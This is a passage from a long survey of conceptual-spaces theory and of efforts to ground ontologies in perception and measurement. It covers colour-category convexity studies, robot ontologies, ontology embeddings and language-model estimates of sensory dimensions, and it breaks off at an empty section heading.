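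Suppose we rate apples from 0 to 10 for sweetness and sourness. The prototype of a cooking apple is at (2, 8) and that of an eating apple at (8, 2). Another apple, mild but not very sweet, is at (4, 3). Its distance d from each prototype is the square root of the summed squared differences in ratings. We can turn this distance into a similarity, s = exp(−c·d), where c controls how quickly similarity falls; here c is 0.2. An apple's similarity to itself is 1, and similarity approaches 0 as the distance grows.

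| | Distance from cooking apple | Distance from eating apple | Similarity to each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dimensions count equally | √(2² + 5²) = 5.39 | √(4² + 1²) = 4.12 | 0.34 and 0.44 | eating apple |
| Squared differences in sweetness count four times | √(4 × 2² + 5²) = 6.40 | √(4 × 4² + 1²) = 8.06 | 0.28 and 0.20 | cooking apple |

The second row might describe someone who wants to make a pudding without adding sugar. This context doubles the length of the sweetness dimension, which puts the apple on the other side of the boundary, although neither the apple nor the prototypes have moved. An ontology with the classes "cooking apple" and "eating apple" would have to put the apple in one of them or define new classes for the pudding.

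This example also shows why nearest prototypes produce convex regions. For a point with sweetness x and sourness y, the squared distance from the cooking apple minus the squared distance from the eating apple is 12x − 12y, because the squares of x and y cancel. An apple at that point is a cooking apple when this difference is negative. The difference changes at a steady rate along any straight line, so if it is negative at both ends, it is negative everywhere between them. With more prototypes, a region contains the points that are closer to its prototype than to any other. The same argument applies to each comparison, so the region is still convex. Mathematicians call the resulting division of the space into cells a Voronoi tessellation.

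The proof requires the same weights for every prototype. Gärdenfors's concepts each have their own weights, which can break the guarantee. For example, if one prototype is at 0 on a line and another is at 4, and distances from the second are multiplied by three, then the points between 3 and 6 belong to the second prototype, and those below 3 or above 6 belong to the first.

### Taxonomies from geometry

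One class is a subclass of another when its region lies inside the other's. If "hot" covers temperatures above 40 degrees, "scalding" those above 60, and "cold" those below 15, nobody has to add axioms saying that everything scalding is hot and that nothing cold is hot, because both follow from the numbers. If we add "tepid", from 25 to 35 degrees, its relations to the other three terms follow too. Twenty terms of this kind need at most 40 numbers, which determine the relations between all 190 pairs.

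Gärdenfors called such statements analytic in the space, meaning that the structure of the space makes them true. Everything green is coloured, since the region for "green" is part of the colour space, and nothing is both green and blue all over, since the regions for "green" and "blue" do not overlap. If one event is earlier than a second, and the second is earlier than a third, then the first is earlier than the third, because time is a line. An ontology needs an axiom for each of these three facts.

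The space also contains information that the axioms would leave out. Gärdenfors describes Jean Petitot's analysis of the consonants b, d, g, p, t and k. One dimension is whether the vocal cords vibrate, as they do for b, d and g. The other is where in the mouth the speaker stops the air. An ontology could state that the six classes share no members, using one statement for each of the 15 pairs, but these statements would not show that some pairs contrast more strongly than others. In Petitot's diagram, the regions for p and d share a border, but those for b and t do not touch, so b and t contrast more strongly than p and d.

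OWL has moved some way towards this. Since 2009 it has let users define a class by a numerical range, such as "hot" for temperatures above 40 degrees. If "scalding" has a higher threshold, a reasoner will work out that everything scalding is hot. But OWL has no operation for finding the nearest prototype, so other software still has to calculate similarity.

Reconstructing a whole taxonomy is harder. If "cat" and "animal" each had a prototype and competed for the same points, nothing could be both. We can avoid this by letting "cat" compete with "moss", and "animal" with "plant", but the two divisions may not agree. On an imaginary scale, the prototype for animal might be at 2, cat at 3, plant at 8 and moss at 9. A thing at 5.5 is then nearer to cat than to moss, and nearer to plant than to animal, so it is classified as both a cat and a plant. To prevent this, somebody who already knows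 the axiom that every cat is an animal has to adjust the prototypes to fit it.

Gärdenfors accepts that some dimensions only sort things into separate classes. For biological species, he measures distance along the branches of the evolutionary tree, so that rats are closer to whales than whales are to fish. But this derives the distances from the taxonomy they were supposed to produce. The claim that most taxonomies could be reconstructed from geometry is convincing for temperatures, colours and speech sounds, but much less so for the biological processes in the Gene Ontology, where it is hard to see what the dimensions would be.

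In his slides, Gärdenfors also favors coordinates because they can save work. Suppose a program stores a stack of blocks as statements that a is on b, b is on c, and so on, and has to work out which blocks are above which. A stack of 100 blocks has 4,950 such pairs. If the program stores each block's height instead, it needs only 100 numbers, and it can tell which of two blocks is above the other by comparing their heights. With several stacks it would need horizontal positions too, since a block can be higher than another without being above it.

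### Green apples and black wine

The simplest way to combine two concepts is to take the overlap of their regions. "Green apple" would be the part of the apple region whose colour is green, just as Harnad's zebra was whatever set off both the horse detector and the stripes detector. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) notes that the overlap of two convex regions is always convex. Joining two convex regions with "or" may not produce a convex region, because there may be a gap between them.

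Overlap gives the wrong answer for many ordinary phrases. Red wine is closer to purple, red hair is orange, and redwood is pinkish brown, so none of these colours is in the region we would use for a red book. Gärdenfors explains this with contrast classes. He takes only the colours that wine can have, which form a small and probably irregular part of the colour space, fills this part out, and treats it as a complete colour space. "White" then applies to the lightest wines, although they are pale yellow.

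The same method works for size. If chihuahuas stand 15 to 23 centimetres tall, dogs in general stand 15 to 80, and "big" means in the top third of the range, then a 22-centimetre chihuahua is a big chihuahua but a small dog. A reasoner with the axiom that everything in "BigChihuahua" is in "BigDog" would wrongly infer that it is a big dog.

The account also predicts that people will use the most basic colour words first, since they only need a contrast. By that rule, the dark wine should be called "black", as it is in Catalan. English and French speakers call it red, and Gärdenfors accepts that the rule has exceptions.

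Cimiano thought fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to some degree, might handle context-dependent words such as "warm" as well as conceptual spaces do. He also asked where a search engine would get each user's interpretation of "warm" unless people published their conceptual spaces on the web. Geometry can describe how a change of context alters a region, but a program still has to find out which context it is in, as Cyc had to.

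### Are colour words convex?

Everything so far assumes that the meanings of ordinary words are convex regions. Colour is the best test of this, because scientists had already built a space for it. That space, CIELAB, gives every colour three coordinates, chosen so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people.

The data come mostly from the World Color Survey, which was meant to check earlier claims that all languages share constraints on colour naming and acquire basic colour terms in a partly fixed order (Kay and Cook, *World Color Survey*). Fieldworkers showed 330 colour chips, one at a time and in a fixed random order, to speakers of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, and asked for a short name for each. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from white to black. Correia and Ocelák (2019), in *Towards More Realistic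 Modeling of Linguistic Color Categorization*, put the average at 24 speakers per language, though some languages had as few as six.

In *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets*, Jäger (2010) first simplified the data with principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation. He concluded that the results supported Gärdenfors's hypothesis in all the languages. The summary of his talk *Colors, features and power laws* is a little more cautious. It describes the regions as convex "with a good approximation" and reports a smooth transition from probable to improbable colour systems, with no sharp line between possible and impossible ones.

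Colour naming is messier than this suggests. Correia and Ocelák dropped 26 of the languages because of borrowed colour words or pressure from other languages, and three more because of doubts about how fieldworkers had collected the data. They then assigned a chip to a category only if more than half of the speakers had used the same word for it. In the 81 remaining languages, the median number of chips without a majority name was 78, almost a quarter of the chart. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) also describes the boundaries as gradual and some categories as more stable than others. Prototypes fit these findings well, since a colour halfway between two of them could belong to either, but a region with a sharp edge is a simplification.

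Real data are never perfectly convex, so researchers measure how nearly convex a category is. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes the measure that the pair introduced in 2020. It divides the size of a category by the size of its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it. If "green" covers 9 chips and its hull covers 12, the score is 0.75. The score of a whole system is the average over its categories, weighted by their size. If the system's only other category covers 30 chips and is perfectly convex, the system scores (9 × 0.75 + 30 × 1) / 39 = 0.94.

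They used the measure to test whether convex systems are easier to learn. They generated many artificial systems, each dividing CIELAB into seven categories, and trained neural networks on them for a fixed time. The more convex a system was, the more accurately the networks classified colours left out of training. This held after controlling for whether flat boundaries could separate the categories.

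However, convexity does not distinguish human systems from all others. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) reports a test with systems that divide the chart by hue and ignore lightness. These systems resemble no human language, but they were slightly more convex than the human systems, and neural networks learned them just as well. Gärdenfors and Jäger told the researchers that they were comfortable with the idea that convexity is necessary but not sufficient, which Gärdenfors had already said in 2004.

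The most demanding test is by Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*. They compared convexity with efficiency, the idea that languages tell listeners as much as possible for a given amount of effort. An efficient system minimises

I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)

where I(M;W) is the number of bits the words carry about what the speaker has in mind, I(W;U) is the information the words give about the actual colour, and β sets how much accuracy matters relative to simplicity.

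For each of the 110 languages, they shifted all the colour categories together round the hue circle, which gave 39 rotated versions. Each rotated version kept the pattern of the categories but put them in the wrong places. Only 13 per cent of the real systems were more convex than all their rotated versions, but 93 per cent were more efficient. A statistical model that used both measures to pick out the real systems became only slightly worse without convexity (log-likelihood fell from −287.5 to −309.0), but much worse without efficiency (−4,010.2).

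Imel and Zaslavsky also generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems and found that many were highly inefficient, but the most efficient systems were mostly convex. Colour words may therefore be convex because languages are efficient, in which case convexity has no special role of its own. This would undermine Gärdenfors's explanation of the pattern, but a program could still use convex regions to represent colour words.

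### Choosing the dimensions

Gärdenfors had conjectured that convexity helps make communication efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky disproved this as a general claim with an example in which the best categories are not convex. In it, a speaker needs to tell a friend either to walk straight (forwards or backwards) or to turn (left or right). On a circle of directions, forwards is at 0 degrees, left at 90, backwards at 180 and right at 270. "Straight" covers 0 and 180 but not the directions between, so it is not convex.

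A defender of Gärdenfors could answer that distance in a conceptual space is supposed to represent similarity. The example assumes that opposite directions are alike for the purpose at hand, so forwards and backwards should be the same point, and "straight" is then a single unbroken region. The same answer works for their counterexample from Northern Paiute, a Native American language in which grandparents and grandchildren use the same term for each other. On a scale of generations, these relatives are at +2 and −2, with parents and children in between. If the dimension is instead the number of generations between two people, both are at 2.

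If this defence lets us redraw the space whenever a category isn't convex, we can make almost any category convex, and the hypothesis excludes almost nothing. Colour avoids this problem because people's judgements of colour differences, rather than their colour words, determined the CIELAB space. Vowels avoid it too, because phoneticians discovered the dimensions used to describe them by studying sound, long after people began using the vowels. Gärdenfors describes a 1961 study by Grant Fairbanks and Patti Grubb that gave each vowel two coordinates, the frequencies of its two lowest resonances. The sounds that at least three-quarters of listeners identified correctly formed convex regions, and so did the sounds they found most representative.

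Such discoveries are rare. Gärdenfors wrote in 1995, and again in 2004, that the main obstacle to his programme was ignorance of the relevant dimensions, and that we had only a sketchy understanding even of how people perceive shape. David Marr and Keith Nishihara proposed describing an animal as a set of cylinders, each with a length, a width and an angle to the next. "Cat" would then be a region in a space of lengths and angles. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) returned to the problem of shape.

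Taddeo and Floridi objected that the designers of Rosenstein and Cohen's robot supplied its coordinate system. The same objection applies to an engineer who builds a conceptual space by hand. Gärdenfors can answer that nobody starts without dimensions. He quotes Quine's argument that some sense of which qualities are close together must be innate, because otherwise "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different", and an animal could never learn from experience.

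Other dimensions come later. Young children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and learn to separate the two only at about five. Some cultures treat time as a circle. Newton distinguished mass from weight, which we cannot do by feel. This is a plausible account of where people's dimensions come from, but it offers little help in finding the dimensions for a concept like "invoice".

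### Negation, quantifiers and ownership

Gärdenfors admitted in 1995 that his approach was weak on negation and quantifiers, where traditional semantics is strong. Negation usually destroys convexity. If "tepid" covers 25 to 35 degrees, "not tepid" covers everything below 25 and everything above 35. A program can still check whether a temperature is in either range, but "not tepid" has no prototype, and a temperature between two members is not always a member. OWL expresses the same class by putting a single operator in front of "Tepid".

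Quantifiers have turned out better than Gärdenfors expected. On the dimension of number, "at least three" and "between three and six" are unbroken stretches, whereas "an even number of" is full of gaps. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that languages have simple words for meanings of the unbroken kind, such as the Polish "kilka", usually glossed as "between three and nine", but apparently not for "an even number of". They also review experiments on learning:

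- With sets of five objects, adults found rules with one boundary, like "at least three", easier to learn than convex rules with two, and these easier than rules with gaps.
- Baboons found both kinds of convex rule equally easy, and rules with gaps harder.
- In a large study from 2026, adults learned "at least 3" better than either "between 3 and 6" or "an even number". The last two differed only after the researchers allowed for people's learning strategies.

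So convexity may help explain which quantifiers get their own words, but a reasoner needs rules for what follows from "every patient has a doctor" and what does not. For instance, it does not follow that one doctor has every patient. Standard logic distinguishes the two statements by the order of "every" and "some", and nothing in the shape of a region on the number line corresponds to that order.

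Some relations fit into a space easily. "Taller than", for example, is a convex region in a space whose points are pairs of heights. A mortgage is harder to represent this way, because no measurement of Ann or of the house at 12 Mill Lane would reveal her mortgage.

For abstract words, Gärdenfors borrowed an observation from the linguist Derek Bickerton about verbs for existence, location, ownership and possession. English uses "be" for the first three and "have" for possession. Bickerton arranged the four notions in a square, with existence opposite ownership and location opposite possession. He reported that no known language has one verb for two opposite corners and a different verb or verbs for the other two. This suggests that some abstract meanings are neighbours, but the square has no distances and does not define owning.

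These gaps make it hard to accept that inference engines would be largely superfluous. In his other 2004 paper, Gärdenfors took the milder position that symbols, geometry and neural networks represent information at three complementary levels. On that view, we might use geometry to decide whether something is tepid, and logic to work out what follows if it isn't.

### What supplies the coordinates

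The pair (4, 3) describes an apple only if somebody tasted or measured one. In a computer file, the numbers are symbols like any others, and a reader needs the labels "sweetness" and "sourness" to know what they mean. We could let the first number stand for sourness and the second for sweetness, and swap the names "cooking apple" and "eating apple". Every distance would stay the same, every region would remain convex, and our apple would still be 4.12 from one prototype and 5.39 from the other.

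Gärdenfors thought his theory ruled out Putnam's reinterpretation of "cat" as "cat*", which stands for cats in some circumstances and cherries in others. Cats and cherries lie in separate parts of the space, so "cat*" does not correspond to a connected region and cannot be the meaning of a simple word. This is a good reason to exclude "cat*", and it resembles Lewis's preference for natural classes, except that the boundaries come from human perception instead of nature. But it does not exclude a reinterpretation that moves every region to an equally good one, such as swapping sweetness and sourness. Imel and Zaslavsky's rotated colour systems are close to real examples, since they give the colour words different referents and are still highly convex.

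Gärdenfors's answer to the wider problem is that a space is more than a set of numbers. People's conceptual structures are connected to their senses, so the meanings are at least partly grounded in perception. In a robot, the coordinates could come from instruments that measure brightness, the delay of a radar echo or the pressure in a mechanical grip. We could not then swap brightness and pressure without rewiring the robot. With a sensor attached, a region can pick out horses, as Harnad's horse detector does, and also register how typical a horse is. But it is the sensor that connects the region to horses, and a reasoner with ordinary class names could have a sensor too.

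Putnam had pointed out a further difficulty with putting meanings in the head. He could not tell an elm from an oak, so the two words would have the same region in his conceptual space, although they mean different things. Gärdenfors replied that the meanings of words in a language emerge from the conceptual spaces of all its speakers, together with a "semantic power structure" that gives some speakers more influence than others. Putnam can defer to experts, as Neuhaus does with birches, but the experts learned to tell the trees apart by looking at them.

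Gärdenfors makes two criticisms of ontologies, and either could be true without the other. The first is that ontologies are poor in content, because they leave out most of what people know about how things resemble each other. The second is that they are ungrounded. An ontology could give the CIELAB coordinates of every colour word, and a program on a computer without a camera could then work out that orange is closer to yellow than to blue. The ontology would have more content, but the program still could not pick out an orange. A scanner that reads the bar code on a parcel has the opposite limitation, since it connects a name to the right parcel but cannot compare that parcel with any other.

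## 2007 to the present: ontologies tied to perception and measurement

### A robot dog with a web ontology

A camera can connect class names to things in view if something in the image distinguishes one class from another. *OBOC* (Mendoza, Johnston and colleagues, 2007) described a system that connected an OWL ontology to the camera of an AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot dog. AIBOs played football in the RoboCup robotics competition, on green felt with an orange ball and colour-coded beacons. The robot's software picked out patches of each colour in the image, and colour terms such as "Orange" stood for what it detected. Axioms then built other classes from these terms, for instance by stating that everything orange is a ball. A reasoner on a separate server inferred each object's class.

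The term "ball" inherits its grounding from the colour detector, much as "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes" in Harnad's example. It also inherits the detector's limits. No team in the robot football league could tell an orange ball from a ripe orange, and robots sometimes mistook orange objects in the background for the ball. Axioms about context can help. The ontology described the goal box as behind a goalkeeper and near the team's own beacon, and one could similarly state that round orange things in a fruit bowl are fruit, although the robot would then have to recognise a fruit bowl.

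One robot can also use another robot's detectors. Suppose robot 2 can detect pink and robot 1 cannot. Robot 2 reports a pink ball and sends axioms stating that pink balls are round, movable and pink. Mendoza and colleagues expected robot 1 to infer that a pink ball is a kind of ball, since its own ontology describes balls as round and movable. This does not follow, because their axioms state only that every ball is round and movable, which allows other things to be round and movable too. Their combined ontology simply adds that pink balls are balls, so some person or program has already matched the terms. Mendoza and colleagues also assumed that "Round" had the same meaning for both robots.

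Mendoza and colleagues reported that the system identified balls and beacons and responded correctly when they changed colours on the pitch or in the ontology. They gave no success rates, and "movable" seems to have had no detector. Users could also type in an object's properties and get back its class, so Boyle's worry about grounding at the edge of a system applies here.

They treated grounding as a matter of degree, with sixteen aspects, including correctness, expressiveness and transparency. Degrees make sense for a detector that is sometimes wrong, but an ontology can become more expressive or easier to inspect without gaining any new connection to the pitch.

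### Coordinates for comparing ontologies

When two ontologies use different terms, matching software usually looks for similar spellings or structure. Dietze and Tanasescu, in *Spatial Groundings for meaningful Symbols*, proposed comparing coordinates instead. Each class gets its own conceptual space, and each instance becomes a point in it. If two ontologies share the space, a program can find the closest match by distance, without anyone linking the instances by hand. Relations such as "part of" stay in the ontology, because distances cannot express them.

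*Blending the Physical and the Digital through Conceptual Spaces*, by Dietze, Benn and colleagues, gives a medical example. An orthodontist measures six angles on an X-ray of the skull, and an ontology classifies each as below, within or above its normal range. That gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, each with a prototype in a six-dimensional space. A program assigns each patient to the nearest prototype.

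| Angle | Patient, in degrees | Prototype values | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of upper jaw | 79.00 | 78, 82, 86 | 78: set back |
| Position of lower jaw | 76.22 | 76, 80, 84 | 76: set back |
| Growth of lower jaw | 116.75 | 106, 126, 146 | 126: normal |
| Tilt of upper jaw | 3.93 | 2.5, 8.5, 14.5 | 2.5: tilted forwards |
| Tilt of lower jaw | 29.49 | 20, 32, 44 | 32: normal |
| Angle between incisors | 136.46 | 119, 131, 143 | 131: normal |

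The diagnostic terms now depend on an X-ray and not only on other terms. However, the geometry contributes less than it seems to, because the prototypes form a regular grid. The nearest prototype is always the one that six separate range checks would select, and OWL can express range checks. The space does preserve how close the decisions were. The growth angle is only 0.75 degrees inside its normal range and the incisor angle only 0.54, which the six labels alone would not show. Dietze and colleagues had not yet built the software, so they had no results from other patients.

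Comparing data from separate sources raises a further difficulty. Dietze, Gugliotta and Domingue, in *Exploiting Metrics for Similarity-based Semantic Web Service Discovery*, built a demonstration that matches requests to web services described in different ontologies. A central maintainer chooses the dimensions, their scales and a weight pᵢ for each, and the service providers supply the coordinates. The distance between two points u and v is

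d(u,v) = √ Σ pᵢ · ((uᵢ − ū)/s_u − (vᵢ − v̄)/s_v)²

where ū and s_u are the mean and standard deviation of the data on u's side, and v̄ and s_v those on v's. This puts different units on one scale, but it can also hide real differences. Suppose homes on one letting site average 50 square metres with a standard deviation of 10, and homes on another average 100 with a standard deviation of 20. A home of 60 square metres on the first site and one of 120 on the second both score 1, so their distance in size is zero.

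Dietze had also made spaces for learning styles, which no instrument measures. Dietze and Tanasescu conceded that their approach seemed to shift the grounding problem from describing instances to defining the space, and that people might then have to align the spaces themselves.

Their paper also proposes an alternative without coordinates, in which people tag one another's tags. One user might tag "tank" with "fish", another with "weapon" and a third with "vehicle", and each marks whether the two things are similar or merely found together. Dietze and Tanasescu thought that the "found together" links grounded the terms in reality. People's reports that cats are found in houses are evidence about cats, but the program has no access to cats except through those reports.

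### A language for publishing conceptual spaces

*Conceptual Space Markup Language (CSML)* (2009) introduced a format for publishing conceptual spaces on the web, so that programs could measure similarity and combine concepts that have no properties in common. In 2010 Raubal and Adams argued for the format using a climate example in which the region for "warm" varied with season and country.

The journal published the reviews. Philipp Cimiano could not tell who was supposed to use CSML and for what, and asked why its designers had not built it on OWL, given that Gärdenfors wanted to link geometry with symbols. Aldo Gangemi asked to see the same example in both CSML and OWL 2, with the inferences each allowed. He also questioned the remark that what is warm in Sweden is not warm in Europe. If the remark meant only that Swedes and other Europeans may disagree about what is warm, ordinary logic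 could already handle it.

Cimiano's question was a good one, since using a separate language meant losing OWL's existing reasoners. According to the programme of Lund University's *Conceptual Spaces at Work* (2012), Adams and Raubal later used a similarity threshold to turn CSML descriptions into OWL ontologies for particular contexts. Suppose a warm day is typically 22 degrees for Swedes and 30 for Spaniards, and the threshold is a difference of 3 degrees. A day at 23 degrees then belongs to the class "WarmForSwedes" but not to "WarmForSpaniards". A reasoner can use these classes, but the class names alone don't show that a day at 24.9 degrees is almost too hot for "WarmForSwedes".

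A CSML file does not connect the value "22" to a thermometer. At the Lund meeting, the geographer Werner Kuhn argued that conceptual spaces need grounding too, because otherwise dimensions are explained by further dimensions without end. He proposed anchoring them in observations that people can share.

### How to ground "water depth"

Kuhn's colleagues applied this idea to the web. Scheider, Janowicz and Adams (2012), in *The observational roots of reference of the semantic web*, agreed with Hayes that nobody can fix reference within a formal language, but thought that he and Halpin had accepted ambiguity too readily. Calendars, street addresses and map coordinates already give people shared referents. In each case, people agree on what to observe and base the technical terms on those observations. Scheider and colleagues wanted more such reference systems to supplement ontologies, which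 constrain their terms only through axioms.

They presented the proposal at a seminar on cognitive science and the Semantic Web. Another participant, Jérôme Euzenat, made the related point that model theory keeps as many interpretations as possible, which suits reasoning but is a defect when people want to communicate one meaning (Gentner, van Harmelen and colleagues, 2012, *Cognitive Approaches for the Semantic Web*).

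Scheider, Janowicz and Kuhn (2009), in *Grounding Geographic Categories in the Meaningful Environment*, had already worked out one category, water depth, in full. It starts from things that people can observe with their own bodies:

1. People can move their attention from one place to another, which the paper calls a step. They can judge whether two steps are equally long and whether they lie in a straight line.
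2. People can tell whether something could move between two places through air or through water. A water body is a largest possible region whose parts are all connected by movement through water. Whatever is neither air nor water counts as solid.
3. People can tell whether a step is vertical.
4. A depth path runs vertically through a water body, with one end touching the air and the other touching solid ground.
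5. The length of this path, in units of a standard step such as the platinum metre bar in Paris, is the water depth at that place.

Nobody has to take the steps physically. A child who can't go down a dark well can drop a brick down it instead and count the seconds until the splash.

The metre bar is what the paper calls a semantic datum, an observable convention that fixes a scale. The axioms for length do not determine the unit, because any true statement that one length is greater than another, or twice another, stays true if we change metres to feet. In the letting example, the two sites would need a common datum for size instead of their own averages.

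The definition is precise enough that its gaps are easy to see. Under it, a river and the sea it flows into are a single water body because water connects them, so "river" and "lake" need further definitions. Scheider and colleagues count both a stick and a sonar as ways of measuring depth, but a stick may sink into soft mud that reflects a sonar pulse. They would then need to specify when mud counts as solid. "Wetland", which they regard as a social construction, is even further from observation. They tested the theory by deriving the category rather than by having people measure rivers, and left its wider use to later case studies.

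They also relied on Quine's observation sentences, on which speakers agree whenever they are in the same situation. But this agreement did not settle what Quine's word "gavagai" refers to. Similarly, shared procedures ensure that people agree about readings without giving each word a unique referent. Agreement about readings is probably enough for hydrologists in two countries who want to combine their data.

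### Robots that search for what an ontology describes

Antonio Chella's laboratory in Palermo placed a conceptual space between a robot's vision software and its ontology. Chella explains in *Grounding Ontologies in the External World* that the vision software turns each simple shape it detects into a point in this space. Boxes occupy one convex region and cylinders another. Two points represent a hammer, one in the cylinder region for the handle and one in the box region for the head, provided the two shapes are suitably arranged. The ontology's symbol "Hammer#1" stands for this pair of points, which the vision software links to the physical hammer.

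Information also flows from the ontology to the senses. If the robot finds a possible handle, the axiom that a hammer has a head makes it search for one. If several kinds of tool have similar handles, it forms competing hypotheses and accepts the most plausible. It can also learn to look for a nail where it has found a hammer. This partly answers Boyle, because the axioms affect where the robot looks as well as what it infers afterwards.

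Chella gives no recognition rates in this short account. The description by shape would also fit a croquet mallet, and it omits what hammers are for. Chella argues that conceptual spaces are easier to inspect than neural networks and need fewer examples. However, the laboratory used a neural network to direct the robot's attention, so the architecture supplements such networks rather than replacing them.

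KnowRob is a robot knowledge system in current use. It loads OWL ontologies into Prolog, a logic programming language, and answers queries from the robot's control software. *A Temporal Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems via LLM-Aided Knowledge Base Management* (2025) describes how KnowRob's second version also includes data about the robot's surroundings in its reasoning, so that the robot can "reason with its eyes and hands". *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) uses KnowRob to compare the qualities of rival plans so that a robot can explain how they differ.

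Only some of the terms in such a system are connected to sensors. *Reasoning Systems for Semantic Navigation in Mobile Robots* (2026) describes an ontology that relates objects to their uses, and uses to subjective meanings. Its developers loaded it into KnowRob for first tests. The ontology includes "Cold" as a characteristic and "Funny" as a meaning. A thermometer could ground "Cold", but "Funny" depends on links that people wrote.

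Terms for a robot's own body should be easier to ground, since the control software can move an arm as well as refer to it. *Extracting Semantics* (2026) distinguishes a robot's knowing what an arm is from its knowing which of its own joints make up an arm. It uses a language model to fill an ontology from the file in which engineers describe the robot's parts, and its results so far are preliminary. The joint names in the resulting ontology correspond to real motors, but only because the engineers' file is correct.

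### Regions learned from axioms

Since about 2018, researchers have also represented ontologies geometrically without measuring anything. A program assigns each individual a point and each class a region, then adjusts them to fit the axioms. The survey *Ontology Embedding* (2024) explains that in these methods a subclass axiom means that one region lies inside another, as in Gärdenfors's theory.

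The cat ontology needs only one dimension. Suppose the program starts with "Cat" from 0 to 3, "Animal" from 1 to 5, "Mineral" from 4 to 9 and Felix at 2. "Cat" extends outside "Animal" by 1, and "Animal" overlaps "Mineral" by 1. A loss function adds these errors to get 2, and the program shifts the numbers to reduce the total. It might finish with "Cat" from 2 to 3, "Animal" from 1 to 5, "Mineral" from 7 to 9 and Felix at 2.5, where the loss is zero.

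Early methods represented classes as balls in many dimensions. As *DELE* (2024) notes, the overlap of two boxes with parallel sides is also a box, while the overlap of two balls is not a ball, so boxes make it easier to represent a class such as "animals that are pets". Representing a relation such as "has parent" as a fixed shift from child to parent also causes a problem, because both of a child's parents land on the same point. *Dual Box Embeddings for the Description Logic EL++* (2023) avoids this by giving each relation two boxes, one for each side of the relation. Another method uses cones, which keep every region convex while allowing negation, which had been a weak point of Gärdenfors's theory.

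People use these embeddings mainly to predict statements that are missing from an ontology. If the point for a protein falls inside the region for an activity, a curator might check whether the protein has that activity. The predictions can be wrong, because a point or region may fall inside another region by accident. Placing "dog" from 2.2 to 2.8 satisfies the axiom that every dog is an animal, but it also puts "dog" inside "cat", which implies that every dog is a cat. *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings* (2023) reports that such methods perform well but often lack formal guarantees, and provides the theory for a method that avoids such conclusions about classes.

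None of these methods connects "Cat" to cats. If we subtract every number in the finished example from 10, "Cat" runs from 7 to 8, "Animal" from 5 to 9 and "Mineral" from 1 to 3, with Felix at 7.5, and the loss is still zero. If the numbers were temperatures, the same change would label hot things as cold, and a thermometer would reveal the error. But the line in the example doesn't measure anything, so there is nothing to check the numbers against. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (2024) describes methods whose domain of interpretation is a space of real numbers. A successful embedding of this kind is another model of the ontology, like the one that used 1, 2 and 3. In 200 dimensions, boxes for the Gene Ontology's 39,906 terms would need about 16 million numbers, and none of them would be a measurement.

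### Coordinates from language models

Language models can supply coordinates that correspond to named qualities, without new measurements. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) used the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent text. They took the vector for a food, such as a banana, and the vector for "a very sweet food", multiplied the two number by number, and added up the products to get the food's coordinate for sweetness.

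They tested this on 590 foods that people had rated for six tastes, by checking whether the method correctly identified which of two foods was sweeter, saltier and so on. The answers from an unadjusted Llama 3 model were right 53.5 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The vectors for general descriptions lay in a different part of the space from those for particular foods. The researchers then trained the model to bring them together, using examples that another language model had written for 123 properties, such as the Nile for "long river". They added human ratings of rocks, smells and music to the training data, but none of taste. Accuracy rose to 72.7 per cent overall, ranging from 60.6 per cent for bitterness to 79.1 per cent for saltiness.

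The sweetness coordinates had a correlation of 0.752 with people's ratings. They were least accurate for foods of middling sweetness, overestimating the sweetness of coffee with sugar and underestimating that of cola.

Kumar and colleagues tested rankings on single dimensions and left similarity, which conceptual spaces are mainly meant to represent, to later work. Other researchers have asked language models for similarity ratings directly. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) collected ten ratings per pair of stimuli from each of several GPT models and compared the averages with human ratings.

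| Sense quality | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 0.42 |

The agreement is strong for colour but much weaker for taste and timbre. One likely reason is that people can describe pitches and colours with standard numbers, but have none for the difference in sound between a flute and an oboe. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested representations from a larger Llama model on similarity ratings and on choosing the odd one out of three objects. It found that they diverged from human judgments on visual dimensions.

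Even a perfect match might not support conceptual spaces. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity does not behave like distance. Distance is the same in both directions, but Tversky's subjects judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea.

Somebody also has to choose the dimensions. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), language models rated nouns on 14 dimensions, including sensation and emotion, for which human ratings already existed. The best model's ratings correlated with the human ones at about 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.87. But when models listed the properties of concepts freely, they did not draw on these dimensions as people do. On the 93 words common to both tasks, models reached 78.4 per cent of the human ceiling for ratings and only 31.8 per cent for free listing.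 A model can therefore rate "justice" for emotion when asked, but its own description of justice may not show that emotion is a dimension people would use.

The vectors in Kumar and colleagues' method come from words, so their system can estimate the sweetness of a banana from its name but has no value for an unnamed fruit on a plate. It also could not detect that its estimate for the sugared coffee was too high, which the researchers knew only because they had ratings from people.

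## 2008 to the present: measuring where the meaning of terms lies

Since 2008, researchers have measured how far dictionaries and ontologies depend on the people who write and read them. They have counted the words a reader must already know to use a dictionary, tested how much one can tell about things from their names in web data, looked for false claims that two names stand for one thing, and compared how experts apply the same classes. This work shows that much of the meaning terms have in use comes from names and readers, but it doesn't test whether a machine could have meanings of its own.

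### How many words a dictionary cannot teach

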